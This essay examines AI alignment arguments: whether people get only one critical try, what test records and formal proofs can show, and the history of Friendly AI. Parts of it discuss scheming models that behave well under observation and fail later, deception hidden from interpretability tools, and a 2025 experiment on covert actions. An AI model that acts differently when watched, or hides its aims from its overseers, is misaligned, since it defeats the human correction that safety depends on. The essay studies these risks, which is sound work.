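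The experiment tested covert actions in artificial situations, which are very different from an attempted takeover, and o3 is an old model. A model may also behave better under observation simply because it has learned what people want to see in a test, without any plan to gain power. On the other hand, the researchers may have missed some awareness, because they could detect it only when a model wrote it down in readable English. The result is good evidence that models can behave differently in tests, but much weaker evidence that any model has the long-term aims that would make this difference fatal.

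### Failures that come early enough

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, gave the best-known reply to Yudkowsky's argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano accepts premise 1. He thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity. He also agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he objects that Yudkowsky often moves from this to the different claim that they can't learn anything about it beforehand, which Christiano rejects.

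He expects researchers to learn a great deal by ordinary trial and error. They can build small models of alignment failures, set standards they don't yet meet for understanding AI systems, and work on open theoretical questions. But nothing forces developers to solve these problems before they build AGI, and nobody can be sure which of the small models resemble the real danger. He concludes that having only one critical try makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has a smaller effect on the scientific one. In a comment under the post, he estimated the risk of losing control in this way as closer to 20% than to 99.99%.

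Sam Marks, then a graduate student in mathematics and later a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, added in another comment that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are any good at it. That would give people some chances to catch them and make corrections. In the arithmetic above, this would mean a period when schemers exist but often fail the tests.

The experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI supports Marks to some extent. In 2022 Karnofsky wrote that AI systems were not yet advanced enough to show the deceptive behaviour that researchers wanted to study. By 2025 researchers were measuring it in systems that could not have taken over anything. But an early warning is useful only if people respond by finding the cause. If they only train the behaviour away, they may end the clumsy period without removing the aims that caused the behaviour. Marks's point also doesn't apply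 to a system that acquires dangerous aims only after it has become skilled.

A participant in the 2026 discussion of Yudkowsky's essay responded to that last case. If a kind of misalignment appears early, people can study it, though what they learn may or may not carry over. If it appears late, they can first get a lot of useful work, including safety work, out of AI systems that don't yet have it. This answer depends on people being able to pause at the useful stage. According to a remark published with *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, much of the disagreement is about whether they can. Progress might be gradual and predictable up to a system that can do research by itself, and then jump to superintelligence unless somebody interrupts it. In that case, people would learn little about the jump from the long gradual period.

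*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a later response to Wentworth, considers whether people could start with a fairly powerful system that accepts correction in familiar settings and carefully improve it until it accepts correction everywhere. The response is sympathetic to this idea but still calls trying to build a superintelligence on that basis reckless and likely to fail.

### Learning anything and learning enough

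Yudkowsky's May 2026 essay set off a long argument about whether Christiano and Marks had misrepresented him. He had already granted in *AGI Ruin* that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. But one participant pointed out that other parts of *AGI Ruin* are extremely negative about how much that information would help. This participant thought Christiano had mildly exaggerated Yudkowsky's view and Marks had summarised it accurately.

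By the end, the participants largely agreed that the question is whether people can learn *enough* before the critical try, not whether they can learn anything. One compared the confusion to Alice asking whether she will sell enough paintings to pay this month's rent, and Bob accusing her of forgetting that selling paintings brings in money. Alice already knows that, but she needs to know how much money she will make.

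One participant said the dispute was about how much transfer there would be, and that the essay contained no arguments that could settle the amount for AI. Marks agreed, and nobody in the discussion gave a figure. He restated his own view, saying that the risk at each level of AI capability depends substantially on what people do beforehand with weaker systems. They can use those systems for alignment experiments, get them to do useful research, and strengthen the world's defences. How well this works depends on how much time people have, whether they use it well, and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones. He thinks Yudkowsky often explains how such preparation could fail but seldom engages with the best reasons to expect it to work.

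The most useful analysis came from a participant who compared Yudkowsky with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. According to the participant, the two disagree about how likely the critical system is to differ from the tested ones in any given respect, and about how many such differences a safety plan can survive. Yudkowsky thinks a single difference would probably be fatal.

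Two people could agree about every mechanism in the argument and still disagree widely about the plan's chance of working, because that chance depends on how likely each dangerous difference is and how many the plan can survive. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there are ten possible dangerous differences, each with an independent 20% chance of occurring. If one difference is fatal, the plan works about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If the plan can survive any two differences and fails only at the third, it works about 68% of the time. If one difference is fatal but each has only a 2% chance of occurring, it works about 82% of the time.

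Another participant argued from experience in forecasting that nothing is entirely unique, that people can usually learn something from similar cases, and that anyone who predicts a sudden break bears the burden of proof. This is a reasonable starting point when the concern is that the situation is new. It is less persuasive when the concern is that the system may act strategically, because the break then comes from a change in what the system could gain. For example, an employee's ten years of honesty with small sums are weak evidence of how they would handle a large sum if a dishonest employee would also have been honest with the small ones.

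Premise 2 is therefore false if it means that survivable trials teach nothing, but plausible if it means that they will not teach enough. The second reading is more plausible for skilled schemers than for other systems. Better and more varied tests can make the first critical try less novel. Kokotajlo himself says that massive, realistic tests, together with ways of keeping a system from recognising them, could make a future first try more like a repeat. But if a system can still recognise the tests, running more of them adds little.

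### What interpretability would have to deliver

If behaviour can't show whether a system is trustworthy, people can try to work out what it is doing from its internal workings, much as regulators could take apart Volkswagen's software. Karnofsky thinks this approach, called mechanistic interpretability, might help with the Lance Armstrong problem. A system might also arrange its internal workings to mislead people, but he expects that to be quite a bit harder than misbehaving in secret.

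Suppose again that developers think there is a 10% chance that a system is a schemer. If a tool caught nine in ten schemers and never flagged a trustworthy system, a clean result would lower that chance to about 1%. Researchers would have to establish the tool's detection rate, which they could do by deliberately building models with hidden aims and seeing how often the tool finds them. Those models would be weaker than the critical system, so the detection rate would also have to carry over to the stronger system.

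Developers would also have to resist continuing to train a system until the tool stopped raising alarms. Training the alarms away would repeat the mistake of Wentworth's executive, because it would favour systems whose dangerous aims the tool can't detect. Developers would instead have to stop after an alarm and look for the cause, which takes time that a company in a race may not want to spend.

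Catching deception would still not be enough if, as Kokotajlo worries, a system sincerely means well in testing and changes its mind after gaining power. The tool would find nothing in testing, because the system would not be lying. To handle this case, researchers would have to understand a system's aims, and how they change, well enough to predict what it would do in a situation it has never been in, as Byrnes's colleagues could for their sensor.

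## Why proof rather than more testing

Premise 3 is that a proof can give a level of confidence about the critical try that trials cannot. To judge it, we need to know how much confidence each method can give. Engineers of flight-control software faced this question decades ago, when computers took over jobs in which a failure could kill everyone on board, and they worked out the limits of testing in some detail.

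### How much a clean test record shows

If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, and smaller when *p* is higher. A tester who has seen *n* trials without a failure can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For example, the bound is about 1% after 300 such trials and about one in a thousand after 3,000.

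Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the best-known target in aviation, less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. The target officially excluded software faults, and they argue that this exemption is unreasonable. The target is less strict than it sounds, since it still allows about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that one system meets it would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

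*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, used a target ten times stricter, one failure per billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Running 10,000 copies side by side would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

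Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result without choosing a confidence level. If a tester starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. A clean record supports a forecast about as long as the record. To expect a billion failure-free hours after a short test, the tester would have to start out expecting close to that many, and would need separate evidence for that expectation.

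Fixing faults found during testing brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less. In one military control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some other large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out by testing means starting a long test again.

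Another idea is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli report an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program, each run on a million inputs, failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder to handle correctly, so where one programmer makes a mistake, another is likely to as well. Developers who want several AI systems to check one another should expect the same problem, especially if the systems learned from similar data.

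### Why more trials would not be enough for AI

The number of test hours needed is a smaller obstacle for AI than for aircraft. Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten copies of an aircraft system to be tested at once. A developer who ran a million copies of an AI system would log three billion hours in about four months. If the worry is about a single decision, such as whether the system would seize a chance at power, 3,000 trials without a failure would be enough to estimate the risk at below one in a thousand.

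The bound holds only if the trials come from the same conditions as the system's later use. Littlewood and Strigini write that nobody could test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure the difference between the two environments. No survivable trial reproduces the conditions of the critical try, so a skilled schemer could pass all 3,000 trials, or three million, and still fail on the critical try.

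The 3/*n* rule therefore supports premise 3 less than it may seem to. It shows that testing is slow even in the best case, when the tests resemble real use. The stronger objection to testing AI is that the tests do not resemble real use.

### How much a proof shows

Somebody who relies on a proof also relies on its assumptions, as Dijkstra's halving program showed. Three researchers at Oxford, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out how to take account of this. They were writing about scientific estimates of very small risks, and their formula applies equally to a proof:

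P(failure) = P(failure given a sound argument) × P(sound) + P(failure given an unsound argument) × P(unsound)

An argument is sound here only if both its logic and its model of the world are good enough. Suppose a proof shows that an AI system has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, but there is a 1% chance of a serious mistake in the proof or its world model. If the chance of catastrophe given such a mistake is 10%, the possibility of a mistake adds 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, to the risk. The total risk is then about one in a thousand, a million times the proved bound.

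With these numbers, nearly all of the risk comes from the second term. A better proof that lowered the bound to one in a trillion would make no practical difference. Reducing the chance of a mistake from 1% to 0.1% would cut the total risk to about one in ten thousand.

The 1% and the 10% are made up, and nobody can measure the real figures for an AI system that does not exist. Price points out that risk managers often have to use rough and disputed expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. Ord and colleagues offer benchmarks for the chance of a mistake. One statistical model of biomedical journals suggests that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and a paper can contain a serious error without being retracted. Hospital staff give the wrong dose about 1–2% of the time. Writing biomedical papers and giving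 drugs are both unlike checking a formal proof, but these rates make one in a billion look very optimistic as a chance of human error.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the physicists who studied whether the Large Hadron Collider could make a dangerous black hole spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that such an estimate rests on a mistake is bound to be far larger than the estimate itself.

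The risk estimate for an earlier collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, contained a mistake. Before the collider opened, physicists put the risk that it would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter below two in a billion per year, partly because cosmic rays cause similar collisions all over the universe and the Moon and the stars have survived them. Five years after it opened, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in this reasoning. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see a surviving planet even in a universe where most planets did not last. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and got an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year. An unsound argument can therefore have a true conclusion, which is why the formula has a separate figure for the chance of failure when the argument is unsound.

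Ord and colleagues call that figure the hardest to estimate. Littlewood and Strigini had found the same difficulty with proofs of software. They note that if a proof is wrong, the program's real failure rate could be anything from very low to very high.

### Where the bugs were in verified software

Researchers have looked for bugs in software that came with a machine-checked proof, so there is some evidence about how proofs go wrong. The best-known case is CompCert, a compiler. Compilers translate what programmers write into instructions for a processor, so a faulty compiler can turn a correct program into an incorrect one.

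*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) describes a tool that Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote to generate random programs, feed each one to several compilers and compare the results. If the results differ, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 unknown bugs. Every compiler they tried crashed on some valid programs and translated others wrongly without warning.

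Yang and colleagues also found bugs in CompCert. It mistranslated a one-line function that checks whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. The result should always be true, but the translated program returned false. This bug and five like it were in a part of CompCert that the proof did not cover. Two more came from the description of the processor that the proof relied on. The description left out the 16-bit limit on numbers in one kind of instruction, so CompCert produced numbers that did not fit. CompCert's developers had assumed that the next program in the chain would reject such numbers, and it did.

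The researchers found no bugs in the part of CompCert that the proof covered, even after about six years of processor time. That part included the stage that rearranges a program to make it faster, where all the other compilers they tested had bugs. By early 2011, the newest version of CompCert was the only compiler in which their tool could not find a wrong translation. CompCert's lead developer had meanwhile extended the proof to cover more of the front end, partly because of their reports.

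*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) showed a similar pattern in distributed systems, which spread their work over several computers that have to stay in agreement even when messages go missing. The researchers found 16 bugs in three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, by reading the code and running the systems while deliberately disturbing the network and file storage.

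| Where they looked | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The verified protocols, which keep the computers in agreement | 0 | None in more than eight months of searching |
| Unverified code linking the verified part to the network and disks | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in two pieces |
| The verification tools | 3 | A tool could pass an incorrect program |
| The specification | 2 | A guarantee failed if the network delivered a message twice |

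The code at these boundaries was only a few hundred lines, a tiny share of everything the proofs assumed to be correct. Fonseca and colleagues also examined known bugs in mature, unverified systems and found many in the protocols themselves. The proofs therefore seem to have eliminated the kind of bug they covered. But the study covered only three research prototypes and may have missed bugs.

This evidence supports premise 3 for the systems' logic, but not for everything around it. The researchers also found the remaining bugs in large part by running the systems and watching them fail, which would be too dangerous on the critical try.

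### Castle Bravo

A world model can also be wrong when experts who know the stakes have built it carefully. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. Its planners had predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15 (Pierce, 2024, *It's the 70th Anniversary of the Castle Bravo Nuclear Test*). Ord and colleagues give the prediction as a range of 4 to 8. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

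The earlier American hydrogen device, Ivy Mike, used liquid fuel. Castle Bravo used a solid compound of hydrogen and lithium, which made the bomb light enough to deliver, as Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains. The lithium came in two forms, lithium-6 and lithium-7, and the designers' model left out the reactions of lithium-7. Ord and colleagues report that these reactions supplied most of the explosion's energy. They classify the omission as a failure of the model, because the designers understood the general theory well enough.

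A formal proof of the yield would not have prevented this on its own. A valid proof that assumed lithium-7 would contribute nothing would have given a yield of about 6 megatons. The first full trial exposed the error, and the designers could learn from it only because nearly everyone survived a bomb two and a half times as strong as predicted.

One failure does not show how often careful calculations fail, and the earlier conclusion that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere was correct. But nuclear physics is a mature science with exact equations, whereas a world model for a superhuman AI system would also have to cover people and institutions.

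### The world model depends on survivable trials too

Premise 2 counts against proof as well as testing, because people can check a world model only against situations they have survived. If those situations differ so much from the critical one that people can't trust a clean test record, they may not be able to trust the model either. Anyone who rejects testing because of premise 2 therefore needs to explain why the world model will be accurate in the critical situation when test results are not a reliable guide to it.

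In the formula, premise 2 raises the chance that the argument is unsound. Strategic behavior by the AI system can also raise the chance of failure if the argument is unsound. A system that wants something its specification forbids has a reason to look for any gap in the model, and a superhuman system might be good at finding one. By contrast, a mistake in a collider's safety report does not make the collider more dangerous, and the physics may well be harmless anyway. If the chance of failure given a mistake were 90% instead of 10%, the total risk in the example above would rise from about one in a thousand to about nine in a thousand.

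Engineers in other fields deal with imperfect models by adding a margin. They build a bridge to carry much more than the heaviest load they expect, and the extra strength covers errors they have not thought of. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this rarely works for software, which tends to fail because of an unusual combination of events rather than too high a load. It is also unclear what a margin would be for an AI system's behaviour. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they could not name one.

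Supporters of proof have long known about this difficulty. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, acknowledged in 2013 that proofs do not guarantee safety, and Andrew Dickson later made a similar argument against guaranteed-safe AI.

The difficulty is smaller for a proof that covers less of the world, because its world model is easier to check. A proof about how a program runs on a chip needs a model of the chip, which engineers can test thoroughly. But such a proof shows little about whether anyone gets hurt unless somebody can connect what happens on the chip to what happens outside it. The need for that connection makes the specification harder to write.

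### What a proof can still add

The best reply is that a proof removes whole classes of error and shows which assumptions are left. Ord and colleagues list three ways an argument can fail: an inadequate background theory, an inadequate model, or a slip in the calculation. They consider one slip in a thousand simple calculations a reasonable guess. At that rate, a 30-step argument has about a 3% chance of containing at least one. Machine checking brings that chance close to zero, apart from bugs in the checker. It doesn't catch errors in the theory or the model, but it lets people concentrate on those.

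A proof can cover rare cases that testers would miss, including the situation a scheming system is waiting for, provided the world model allows for it. If a proof really did show that a system could not send a message outside its laboratory, it would not matter how well the system could recognise a test.

More importantly, people can often check an assumption without staging the situation in which it matters. Physicists could not have tested Castle Bravo's full yield without exploding the bomb. But had they questioned the assumption that lithium-7 does nothing, they could in principle have tested it by firing fast neutrons at a small sample. The same goes for assumptions about chips, locks and radio links. A lithium sample does not behave differently because it is in a laboratory, so the problem of strategy disappears for assumptions like this one. It remains for assumptions about what the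 AI system wants and about people whom the system might persuade or deceive.

This reply is strong, but it depends on people noticing the assumptions and acting on them. A proof can list only what its writers thought to put into the model, and even a stated assumption can go unchecked. Chapar used a published method that explicitly assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates in a way that can lose or duplicate messages. As a result, one user could see the answer to a message without seeing the message.

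It is also unclear whether anyone could find such a proof for a powerful AI system. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification of life-critical computers is practical only if engineers design the system with verification in mind. Today's leading AI models get most of their abilities from training, and nobody designs their inner workings to make proof easy. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) report in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* that even for ordinary software, there is considerable disagreement about whether machine-checked proof is practical outside a few expensive projects.

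Experiments also cannot settle whether proof is the better method at the highest levels of reliability. Butler and Finelli observe that researchers can compare formal verification with other methods only on systems that fail often enough to produce data. For systems that almost never fail, the comparison would take as long as the tests that formal verification is meant to replace. Premise 3 therefore rests partly on extrapolation from cases like CompCert, in which people could count the failures.

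Developers can use more than one method. Ord and colleagues recommend several independent arguments, so that if one fails another may still hold. The main safety study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider took this approach. It first argued that any black hole would quickly decay. It then argued that one that did not decay would keep its electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have exposed any danger. Finally, it argued that even a stable, neutral black hole would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

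Suppose there is a 1% chance that a proof about an AI system is unsound and a 10% chance that tests of the system are misleading. If these errors are independent, the chance of both is 0.1%. They will not be independent if the tests use the same faulty specification as the proof, or if both rely on the same mistaken idea of what the system could do.

Tests add most when they target the proof's assumptions. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of testing tools on this principle, focusing on the interfaces between the verified code and everything else rather than on the verified code itself. The tools detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

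## How Friendly AI used the argument

The researchers behind Friendly AI hoped to prove that an AI system would keep its goals while it rewrote its own code, perhaps a million times. Such a proof avoids much of the difficulty with world models because it mostly requires a model of a computer chip. The idea took several years to form. Yudkowsky's first long text on the subject begins with what was at stake.

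### The stakes came first

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that an AI system might quickly improve itself far past human ability, so the harm from failure and the benefit from success could both be arbitrarily large. For the same reason, he ruled out safeguards that depend on the system having limited intelligence or believing something false. He thought they might work very well for a while and then fail completely. This concern is an early form of premise 2, because such a safeguard would pass every trial on a weak system.

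He also described an openly fantastical kind of perfect software, which would fit into twenty lines of code and which its designers would know to be perfectly reliable for reasons anyone could follow. He added in a footnote that a programmer who felt no anxiety about a Friendly AI would be "very far from perfect". His actual design included layers of mistake detection and a hardware "flight recorder". A flight recorder is useful only if someone survives to read it, so he was still planning for some survivable errors.

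Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) describes what changed his mind. In late 2002 he looked back at AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that, so far as they made sense at all, they would have ended in disaster. Even in 2001, he writes, he had accepted Friendly AI as a consideration without really believing that he could fail, like a teenager who knows about car accidents but doesn't wear a seat belt. He had also made careful arguments for going ahead at full speed. He came to see that a good argument for taking a risk does not reduce the risk, and that even the best project available might not be good enough. Given how little he had known, only the rule "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe" would have saved him.

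This rule follows from premises 1 and 2, but the post does not mention proof. A reader brought up proof in the comments, arguing that nobody could call an AI system robust without mapping its code to a proof. The reader gave the example of an overflow error that changes the value the system puts on cheesecake from 10⁻³ to 10⁵⁰.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, thought the plan of solving Friendliness first was risky. He expected that people who worked on it without a concrete AGI design would miss important things, and that somebody else would build a powerful AGI before they finished. Another reader replied that speed is pointless unless the plan leads to a good outcome. That is a fair answer to the worry about speed, but it doesn't address the lack of a concrete design, which makes it hard to prove theorems about the machine.

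### What they wanted to prove

*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a chapter in a book Bostrom co-edited, gives Yudkowsky's reasons for wanting proof. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) considers the objection that Friendly AI is impossible because a powerful system could edit its own code and remove any constraint. He replies that being able to change one's goals is not a reason to want to. He would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. Likewise, he argues, a system that wanted good things for people would avoid turning itself into one that didn't.

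This reply covers deliberate changes but not accidents. A system might accidentally damage its goals while rewriting part of itself to run faster. Yudkowsky compared this to designing a chip with 155 million transistors, which nobody can patch after it leaves the factory. Engineers therefore prove such chips correct. A person chooses the intermediate steps, a theorem-proving program fills in the detail, and a simple verifier checks the result. People can't reliably check billions of steps, and the theorem provers of the time could not find such long proofs alone because the number of possibilities grew exponentially. Yudkowsky hoped that an advanced AI system could be both as inventive as a mathematician and as reliable as a verifier. He called this "one way" its goals might stay knowably stable, but did not work out the details.

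The 2010 paper uses chess to explain what such a proof would cover. Nobody could tell by inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, that it would beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. But inspection might show that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted the same kind of assurance about what an AI system is trying to do, given what it knows.

Friendly AI proponents held goals to a stricter standard than tactics because the system might not correct a mistake in its goals. When a tactic fails, the system can update its model of the world and try something else, but if it damages its goals while rewriting itself, it will judge the damage by its new goals and may find nothing to correct. So each rewrite is a critical try for the assumption that it leaves the goals intact, at least if the system is by then too powerful for people to step in.

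The paper understates the risk of tactical mistakes. A system with excellent goals could still release an organism to wipe out malaria and be wrong about its other effects. If the organism killed everyone, the system could update its model but not try again. A well-meaning and very capable system would presumably take great care over such decisions, but the proof would not cover them. Even a complete success for Friendly AI would therefore leave some critical tries to the system's own judgement.

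### A million changes in a row

The paper says that a system improving itself may need to make a million code changes, one after another, without any of them having catastrophic effects. If each change has an independent chance *p* of a catastrophic error, the chance of at least one such error in *N* changes is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

For a million changes, this gives:

| Chance of error per change | Chance of at least one error in a million changes |
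|---|---|
| One in 100,000 | 99.995% |
| One in a million | 63% |
| One in 10 million | 9.5% |
| One in 100 million | 1% |

Even an error rate of one in a million per rewrite makes disaster more likely than not over the whole series. To have a 99% chance of avoiding it, the system needs an error rate of about one in a hundred million. By the 3/*n* rule, a tester would have to see 300 million rewrites without a catastrophic error to be 95% confident of that rate. Someone who judged a design by intuition might give it a 40% chance of working without noticing that the risk recurs at every rewrite.

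The calculation depends heavily on the errors being independent, and Yudkowsky's best argument for proof is that it removes the independence. He made it in a September 2005 mailing-list comment, which MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* quotes. He wrote that what matters about a formal proof is that, if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. The point is "not that it's certain", since the axioms might be inconsistent.

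If a person makes one slip per thousand steps, a ten-step proof by hand has about a 1% chance of containing a slip, and a ten-thousand-step proof almost certainly contains one. In a machine-checked proof, one small program applies the same rules to every step. If the program and the rules are sound, every step is sound however long the proof is, but a flaw in either may make even a short proof worthless.

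The same goes for a series of a million rewrites. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a flaw in something all the proofs share, such as the checker or the description of the chip, and the proofs are otherwise perfect. Then the chance of disaster is at most 1% for the whole series, however many rewrites it contains. This argument for proof doesn't require certainty, so it is much stronger than the popular idea that a proof would make AI perfectly safe.

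Consistent axioms are enough to trust a proof of a claim such as "this program never reaches a forbidden state," even though they can still imply some other false statements. If the claim were false, the program would reach that state after some number of steps, and anyone could prove this by following those steps. Axioms that also proved the claim would be inconsistent. This holds only for the program as the axioms describe it, so the description has to match the chip.

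The 2010 paper calls the chip an "almost perfectly deterministic environment", but even rare faults could matter. If electrical faults had a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophically corrupting each rewrite, the risk would be back at 63%, however good the proofs were. Engineers can make such faults much rarer by storing data redundantly and checking it for errors, but they would still have to include the remaining risk in the calculation.

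A deeper problem is that the system has to trust its next version, which will also make changes based on proofs. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. So a system can't use its axioms to prove that a successor with the same axioms will prove only true statements. It could trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then every rewrite would weaken them further, and a million rewrites might use up their strength. MIRI's researchers worked on this problem in the 2010s and found only partial solutions.

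Yudkowsky knew that the proofs also require a program whose goals people can locate and describe. He wrote that no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do, but that engineers can still build chips that multiply correctly because they deliberately choose designs they understand. He compared alchemists with the researchers who had expected early neural networks to become intelligent. He also warned that somebody might build a powerful AI by piling up algorithms that worked, without deeply understanding the combined system. Today's leading models are much closer to such a system than to the multiplying chip.

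### A stable goal can be the wrong goal

Yudkowsky distinguishes technical failure, in which an AI system doesn't work as its builders think it does, from philosophical failure, in which they build the wrong thing. Proofs about how a system rewrites itself protect against technical failure but not philosophical failure, because if the builders start with the wrong goal, a million flawless rewrites will preserve it.

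The 2010 paper gives a reason to expect some such mistake. It says that an AI programmed with the explicit moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. The paper also opposes letting values drift at random, since most random changes would make them worse. It suggests that the system might do what people would have told it to do if they knew everything it knew, or could think as fast as it could. The system might learn human values by observing people and asking questions.

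This is more promising than a fixed list of rules, but it is much harder to write as a specification, because a theorem about it would need a precise account of what people would want if they knew more, and nobody has one. The proofs therefore cover the million later changes and leave the first version's goals to human judgement, where a mistake could be just as final as one in a later change.

Friendly AI also faced early doubts about whether it had the right picture of the problem. In a conversation recorded by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn said of the Singularity Institute's work that "it's as though we're trying to defuse a bomb." Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, understood the wish to be conservative about dangerous possibilities but worried that the whole bomb-defusing framework might be "completely off". If so, a programme based on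 proof would have a serious problem. General caution can be useful even when people are wrong about the form AI will take, but a theorem about systems that edit their own code and have explicit goals may not apply to a different kind of system.

### What cryptographers learned about "provable security"

By 2013 MIRI was trying to correct the impression that it expected proof to make AI perfectly safe. Muehlhauser's post from that year draws on cryptography, where people had called systems "provably secure" for decades and attackers had broken some of them.

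His main example is an encryption system that Michael Rabin published in 1979. The user picks two secret prime numbers and publishes their product, *n*. The sender encrypts a message, written as a number, by squaring it, dividing by *n* and sending the remainder. Decrypting means finding a square root, which is easy for someone who knows the two primes. Rabin proved that anyone who could decrypt messages efficiently could also factor *n* efficiently, that is, find the primes. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, though, so even with a perfect proof of this kind, the system's security depends on an unproved assumption.

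The cryptographer Ron Rivest soon pointed out another weakness. An attacker who can trick the user into decrypting a chosen message has a much easier job. A toy version with *n* = 77 shows why:

1. The attacker picks the number 10 and squares it to get 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77.
2. The attacker gets the user to decrypt 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder: 10, 32, 45 and 67.
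3. Suppose the user's program returns 45. The attacker subtracts 10 and gets 35.
4. The largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, which is one of the secret primes.

With an answer of 32, the attacker could work out the other prime, 11. An answer of 10 or 67 would not help, so the attacker would try again with another number. Rabin's proof is correct, and the attack follows from it, because anyone who can decrypt can factor, and the attacker can get the user to decrypt. The formal definition of security did not include an attacker who could ask the user to decrypt chosen messages.

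Later attackers found other things the definitions had left out. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of the widely used RSA encryption system by studying the error messages it sent back after failed attempts. Others have broken systems by measuring how much power a computer uses, or what radiation it gives off, while it encrypts. Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme with a proof of security, and two years later Hwang and colleagues showed how to break it easily. The four-page proof contained an error that nobody had noticed.

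MIRI concluded that no system can be provably secure, safe or friendly in the strongest sense, because there is always a chance that the specification or the proof is wrong. Muehlhauser expected friendliness to be harder to specify than security, since it involves a lot of philosophy, which people are notoriously bad at. He valued proof because, other things being equal, it gives more confidence than people could have without it. He did not expect anyone to verify a whole AGI. One possibility was to build a system in layers and prove things only about the layer in charge.

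After all these caveats, his summary is surprisingly strong. He says that "if we prove it correct, it might work," and that if we don't, "it definitely won't work." The cryptography examples support only the first claim. The second has to rest on something like the argument about a million changes.

That argument shows only that the total risk must be low, and there are other ways to lower it. If the old version of a system checked each new version and caught 99% of the catastrophic errors, an error rate of one in a million would become one in a hundred million, the rate the calculation requires. A system that made a thousand large changes instead of a million small ones could have an error rate of one in 100,000 with the same total risk. Both alternatives have problems, since a damaged version might hide the damage from the check, and large changes are probably more error-prone than small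 ones. These problems are reasons to think that unproved systems would be dangerous, but they fall well short of showing that every one would fail.

### The record and the 2026 denial

In his May 2026 essay on irretrievability, Yudkowsky complained about people who think MIRI once tried to prove AI mathematically safe. He wrote that this is "not a kind of thing that math can do in principle" and that "we knew that from the start." He also denied ever saying that people should get everything right from pure theory, and added that there are other reasons to think mathematically.

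Much of the record supports him. The 2005 comment says that a proof is not certain. The 2006 draft offers proof as one possible way to keep goals stable, and the 2010 paper says that nobody can guarantee how a system's interactions with the world will turn out. In 2013 Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI's staff tried to avoid phrases like "provably Friendly" because so many people misunderstood them. He had looked for an example of Yudkowsky using that phrase and found none.

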